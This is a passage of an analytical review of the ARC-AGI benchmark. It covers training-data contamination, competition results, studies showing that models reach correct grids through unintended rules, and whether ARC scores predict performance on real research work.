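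ARC Prize found a sign of such training when it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received grids of digits, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Yet its reasoning included "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which match ARC's colour code. Chollet and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained plenty of ARC material. They believe that a new form of overfitting is helping models on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but could not tell whether it was deliberate or how much it helped.

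Knowing ARC's colour code may not have helped models much, because knowing that 3 means green doesn't tell a solver which shape to paint. A person might also know the code from reading one article about ARC. A better test is to change the symbols that stand for the colours, since a solver that has understood the rule should still be able to apply it. Melanie Mitchell's team ran a preliminary test of this kind, described in an appendix to a paper on ConceptARC, and the results suggest that models have overfitted to the usual digits on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

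New hidden sets can't solve this problem as long as the hidden tasks resemble the public ones. ARC Prize (2025) accepts this and says benchmark design has to change, which is part of the case for using games in ARC-AGI-3. Recent models' success on those games is some evidence that they have learned more than how to solve one type of puzzle. But the new format is now public, and companies can train on games too.

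### The offline competition

The annual ARC-AGI-2 competition removes several of these worries. The *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* rules require entries to run without internet access and winners to publish their code. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) gives the limits as four NVIDIA L4 graphics cards and 12 hours for all 240 hidden tasks, or three minutes per task. On those cards, a mid-sized open model, Qwen3.8-27B, can write about 21 million tokens in the whole run. Even in its cheaper setting, o3-preview used 33 million tokens on 100 easier tasks.

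The NVARC team won in 2025 with 24.03%, at $0.20 per task. Its main technique was test-time training, in which the system makes altered copies of a new task's demonstrations, briefly trains the model on them and then has it predict the answer. NVARC also relied heavily on artificial puzzles. The runner-up, the ARChitects, scored 16.53% with a model that repeatedly refines its own answer and compares how plausible the answer looks from different perspectives.

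Chollet and colleagues wrote after that competition that better engineering could close most of the remaining gap in accuracy, but that matching human efficiency would take new scientific ideas. Faisal reports that less than a year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the private tasks, and four teams passed 85%.

Frieder describes a system descended from program search that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several independent agents, all running the same language model, write programs for a task and test them in separate workspaces. A refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed grids. Frieder fitted a model with 176 billion parameters onto modest hardware by removing parts of it and storing much of the rest at three bits per number.

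If Frieder's account is typical, engineering has raised accuracy and reduced the cost of each correct answer, so the distinction that Chollet and colleagues drew looks doubtful. This objection doesn't apply if efficiency is defined as it is in Chollet's ratio, because the cost of a test run doesn't measure that kind of efficiency.

The 2026 results weaken two of the criticisms. Neither a huge computing budget during the test nor a company's servers having received the questions can explain the score of 91.25%. Leaked tasks are also less likely to explain GPT-6.2's score of 95.8% on the semi-private set, since much smaller models now do nearly as well on tasks that have stayed private.

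The results don't answer the criticism about practice, because a team can train its model for as long as it likes before the 12 hours begin. One of Frieder's final entries used a version of the model with extra reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

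## Whether correct answers to grid puzzles show general reasoning

ARC Prize scores only the finished grid, so a solver can earn full credit with an unintended rule, such as recolouring cells that touch when the puzzle is about size. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, leads a team that has tried to measure how often AI systems solve ARC-style puzzles with such rules.

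### Many puzzles for one concept

Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, argued that one correct answer can't show that a solver has grasped an idea such as counting, because some other strategy may happen to work on that puzzle. They therefore made ten new puzzles by hand for each of 16 concepts, each with three test grids, for a total of 480 test grids. For sameness, one puzzle requires the solver to keep only the shapes that match, and another to keep only the lines that point the same way. In a third, the solver must copy both halves of a divided grid if they are identical, but only the left half if they aren't.

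A solver that understands sameness should solve nearly all of these puzzles, and one that relies on a trick should fail many. The team kept them easy for people so that a failure would point to a missing concept rather than a hard puzzle.

With three guesses per test grid, people averaged 91%, the program that won the first ARC competition 51%, and GPT-4 19%. People scored between 83% and 97% on every concept. The program scored 77% on extending lines to a boundary but only 23% on copying. That is about what one would expect from a list of hand-written operations that covers some concepts better than others. People's mistakes were often near misses, such as copying the right object but erasing the original.

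### Right grids from unintended rules

By 2025, AI models could match people on ConceptARC, so the team behind it began asking models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from cognitive science between performance, which is what someone scores on a test, and competence, which is the ability the test is supposed to measure. For example, a pupil who has memorized the answer key can score well without having that ability.

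They gave the 480 puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and sorted the models' rules into three groups. An intended rule uses the concept the designer had in mind. An unintended rule fits the demonstrations without using that concept, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit them. When four team members independently classified the same 192 rules, any two agreed about 85% of the time. The team compared the models' rules with rules that people in the 2023 study had written after solving a puzzle.

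At medium reasoning effort and without tools, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right from text, and people got 73% from pictures. The human figure is lower than the earlier 91% because only the first guess counts here. When o3 had to work from images, its score fell to 5.6%. The next table shows the models' results when they could also run Python code.

| Solver | Right grid from text | Right grid from images | Intended rule from images | Right answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
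|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% | 27% (text) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% | 19% (text) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% | 28% (text) |
| People | not tested | 73% | not known | 7% (images) |

The scores overstated reasoning when the puzzles were presented as text and understated it when they were presented as images. With text, more than a quarter of o3's correct answers came with a rule that missed the point of the puzzle. With images, all three models gave the right rule for more puzzles than they solved. They often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place, so a low score on images partly reflects poor visual perception.

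One ConceptARC puzzle shows how the rules differ. The demonstrations contain several objects, and the top and bottom ones disappear. One person wrote "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only", and Claude's rule was much the same. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, breaking ties by the digit that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. o3's rule was to remove every object of the smallest size.

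A made-up puzzle of the same kind shows how this can happen. Each row gives the sizes of four objects, from top to bottom, and what each rule would remove:

| Grid | Sizes in cells | Top and bottom | Two smallest | All of the smallest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 2, 5, 6, 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Demonstration 2 | 2, 5, 6, 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | only the 2 |
| Test | 6, 2, 3, 5 | 6 and 5 | 2 and 3 | only the 2 |

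A careful solver would have noticed that the second demonstration contradicts o3's rule. Gemini's rule fits every demonstration and fails only on the test grid, as it did in the real puzzle.

Other unintended rules still give the right answer. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row, but Claude's rule was to list the digits that occur least often and return the second smallest. This rule ignores position, yet its answer would earn full credit under ARC's scoring.

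### Whether the comparison with people is fair

People saw the puzzles as pictures, while the models that gave odd rules received them as digits. Someone given rows of digits might also notice that one number is bigger than another. Beger and colleagues grant that nobody has tested this. They answer that other researchers had taken high scores on this same text encoding as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and that the shortcuts undercut that inference whatever people would do with digits. This is a good answer about the benchmark, but it doesn't settle whether the models lacked the concepts or just used the easiest method for solving puzzles given as numbers. Even when o3 was given images, 30% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, but it could use Python to turn the images back into numbers.

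The missing human rules are a bigger problem. About 19% of people's right answers came with no usable rule or one too vague to classify. Excluding those answers raises people's share of unintended and wrong rules from 7% to about 9%. If all the missing and vague rules had been unintended or wrong, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's 27%. That is unlikely, since people who write unclear instructions may still have understood the puzzle, but the real gap could be much smaller than 20 percentage points.

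If a correct grid counts only when the rule given with it is the intended one, o3 succeeded on 55% of all the puzzles and people on between 54% and 68%. The figure for people depends on how many of their unclassified rules were the intended ones. On this measure o3 loses its lead over people, but it may not be far behind.

A model may also state a rule that it didn't use to produce its grid. The team found that the rule and the grid matched in over 90% of cases, but a match doesn't show that the model used the rule. When each model attempted 48 of the puzzles three times, its rule fell into the same group all three times in only about 55% of cases. The percentages describe how often models take shortcuts, not a settled way of solving any particular puzzle.

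A defender of ARC can argue that an unintended rule is valid if it fits the demonstrations, because a few examples never determine a single rule. Beger and colleagues agree that such rules aren't mistakes. The important difference between rules is how soon they fail on new grids. In one puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one whose colour filled the smallest share of its bounding box. That rule works on all three of the puzzle's test grids but fails when the bottom shape is solid.

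### Newer models and more test grids

The three models are now old, and Beger and colleagues reply only that their distinction applies to any model. Two studies from 2026 address this objection better because they test later models and check whether a rule still holds in further use.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, took the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and asked five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to use each rule in five ways:

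- write a program that carries it out
- say which of five new examples follow it
- invent a new example
- repair a faulty example
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

The models produced the right grid on 63% to 89% of tasks, but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58%. The models passed all five tests on 1% to 8% of 50 new puzzles that the team wrote.

Those drops are less dramatic than they look, because a solver with an independent 85% chance of passing each of five tests would pass all five only 44% of the time. To separate this effect from real gaps in understanding, the team retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had passed every test. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tests, and in 20.2% of trials with one test repeated five times. Most of those failures therefore came from ordinary unreliability, and a smaller share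 came from the variety of tests. The new puzzles also lack a proper human baseline, since the team kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it.

Beger and colleagues put more weight on another result. When a model had written a correct program for a rule but got one of the other tests wrong, its wrong answer matched the program's output only 21% of the time. They call this direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. But a low figure was to be expected, because an answer that breaks the rule will nearly always disagree with a program that follows it. The model also took each test in a new conversation, where it had to work out the rule again without seeing its program.

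For *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues wrote a program that generates ConceptARC-style puzzles and used it to make 1,600, each with ten test grids. The best of eight open models, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. Careless slips alone would not explain this well, because a solver that knew every rule and slipped on one grid in twenty would still get all ten right about 60% of the time. In many puzzles, the model had probably either found a rule that worked for only some of the grids or failed to apply the right rule reliably.

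The same study contains evidence in the models' favour. Mondorf and colleagues looked at Qwen's internal activity after it had read a puzzle's demonstrations, and measured how often two puzzles that share an operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, lie closer together in that activity than two that don't. Chance would give 50%. The figure reached 73% in the network's middle layers, and was still 72% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. So the model seems to represent "recolour" as something that very different puzzles have in common, although nobody has shown that it relies on this representation when it answers.

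None of these studies covers the models released this autumn, which may well make fewer such errors. ARC-AGI-3 also makes it harder to succeed with an accidental rule, because a player's idea of how a game works has to work across several levels. The older grid puzzles are still scored without such a check.

### How narrow the test is

A solver that found the intended rule every time would still have shown only that it can find rules for coloured grids. In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, written in response to o3-preview's score on ARC-AGI-1, Pfister and Jud (2025) argue that those grids are an unusually easy kind of problem in two respects.

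ARC puzzles differ from many real problems in two ways. First, someone has already framed the problem. Every task asks for the simplest rule that turns one grid into another, and every rule combines operations from a small set. The solver can therefore skip deciding what matters and how to represent it, which is the hard part in much of life. Second, each starting grid has exactly one correct result, so a solver can test any number of candidate rules on the demonstrations before answering. Outside the puzzles, a wrong attempt can have consequences. A person who presses the wrong buttons on an unfamiliar coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver may get no second attempt. A simulation can help only when someone already understands the situation well enough to build one. Pfister and Jud conclude that trying out masses of combinations can earn a high ARC score but can't be the basis of general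 intelligence.

The argument about testing candidates is strong, and the history of program search on ARC supports it. The argument about a small stock of operations is weaker, because even a short list of concepts can be hard to write down. The winner of the first competition used 142 hand-written operations and still failed most of the private tasks. Pfister and Jud themselves note that Chollet's list of core knowledge omits ideas that the tasks use, such as logical "and" and "or".

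ARC-AGI-3 meets part of the objection, because players have to discover the goal and every experimental move counts against them. But the games still leave out language. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) accepts that ARC tests visual and spatial reasoning, but points out that much human thought uses language to deal with categories and relations that can't be seen. No version of ARC includes reasoning of this kind, such as working out whether a contract has been broken.

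Small networks trained only on grid puzzles can score well on them with few other abilities. Mondorf and colleagues trained one, VARC, on the demonstrations of their 1,600 puzzles. It has 18 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and Qwen3.5-27B has about 1,500 times as many. With three demonstrations per puzzle, VARC got 17.6% of the test grids right. With 24, it got 77.4%, more than any of the eight language models got with three. VARC can't read a sentence or add two numbers. It also groups puzzles by operation more clearly than Qwen does, at 86%, so such internal grouping isn't a sign of general ability either.

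VARC's result also supports Chollet in one way, because his claim was always about learning from very few examples. The network mostly failed with the usual number of demonstrations of each rule and needed 24, eight times as many, to do well. The comparison does show that a machine can be skilled at these puzzles without any general ability, just as a chess program can be skilled at chess.

### Whether ARC Prize moved the goalposts

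In response to the criticism that ARC is too narrow, ARC Prize says that the benchmark tests how well a system learns within a limited domain, and that passing it doesn't prove AGI. Critics can fairly ask whether ARC Prize would have said this when AI systems were still failing the test.

Chollet has largely accepted that solving ARC's puzzles does not prove general intelligence, beginning with his own list of the test's weaknesses in 2019. When o3-preview did well in December 2024, he wrote that ARC was "not an acid test for AGI", as Pfister and Jud report. The ARC Prize Foundation took the same view of ARC-AGI-3 before any model had come close to beating it. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, carefully limited his claim to the test when he described the model as effectively level with humans "on this benchmark".

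Even so, the claim about what a high score shows is narrower than it was in 2019. If a human-level score meant what Chollet supposed then, the scores of 2026 would be close to proof of a very general ability. "Learning within a limited domain" is a much more modest description, and it is hard to reconcile with the foundation's continuing claim to have the only benchmark that measures progress towards AGI.

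Some people see the foundation's plan for an ARC-AGI-4 as another shift of the target. Chollet has a principled defence, having said since 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. On that view, making new versions is the method, and each version that is easy for people and hard for AI is evidence that AI still lacks something. But this means that a perfect score is only weak evidence of general intelligence, even though a low score is evidence against it, so no single version can be the test for AGI that the name "ARC-AGI" suggests. In 2024 Chollet hoped for an "enduring" successor in the same format, but ARC-AGI-2 lasted less than two years and ARC-AGI-3 about six months.

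The accusation that ARC Prize moved the goalposts is therefore only partly fair. It has consistently said that a pass wouldn't prove AGI, but it has quietly dropped its stronger claim about what a pass would show. It could avoid this suspicion with ARC-AGI-4 by stating, before testing begins, which other abilities a high score should predict.

### ARC scores and paid work

Performance on research work is a rough check on that kind of prediction. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported hand-graded results for six models on tasks drawn from Epoch AI's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

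The models were weak in areas similar to those that Pfister and Jud say the grid puzzles leave out. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. An ARC puzzle has one right answer and gives a solver little chance to show that kind of judgement.

But Epoch judges models by the standard for a research organization's staff, which most of the people who supplied ARC's human baselines would presumably also fail to meet. Nobody would conclude that those people lack general intelligence. Two Claude models did match a contractor's work on analysing a data centre. The sample is also small. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round of the exercise used 11 tasks.

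Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give general reasons why benchmark scores overstate how well models do useful work: benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train their models for the benchmarks. Scores can also understate what a model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved long-standing mathematical problems when it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

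Only two leading models can be compared, and their ranking on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the software harness. Fable 5.2, which is ahead on Epoch's tasks, leads on ARC-AGI-3 only with the Standard harness. Testing whether ARC predicts performance at work would require ARC and work-task scores for many models, preferably including some that do well on other benchmarks but badly on ARC.
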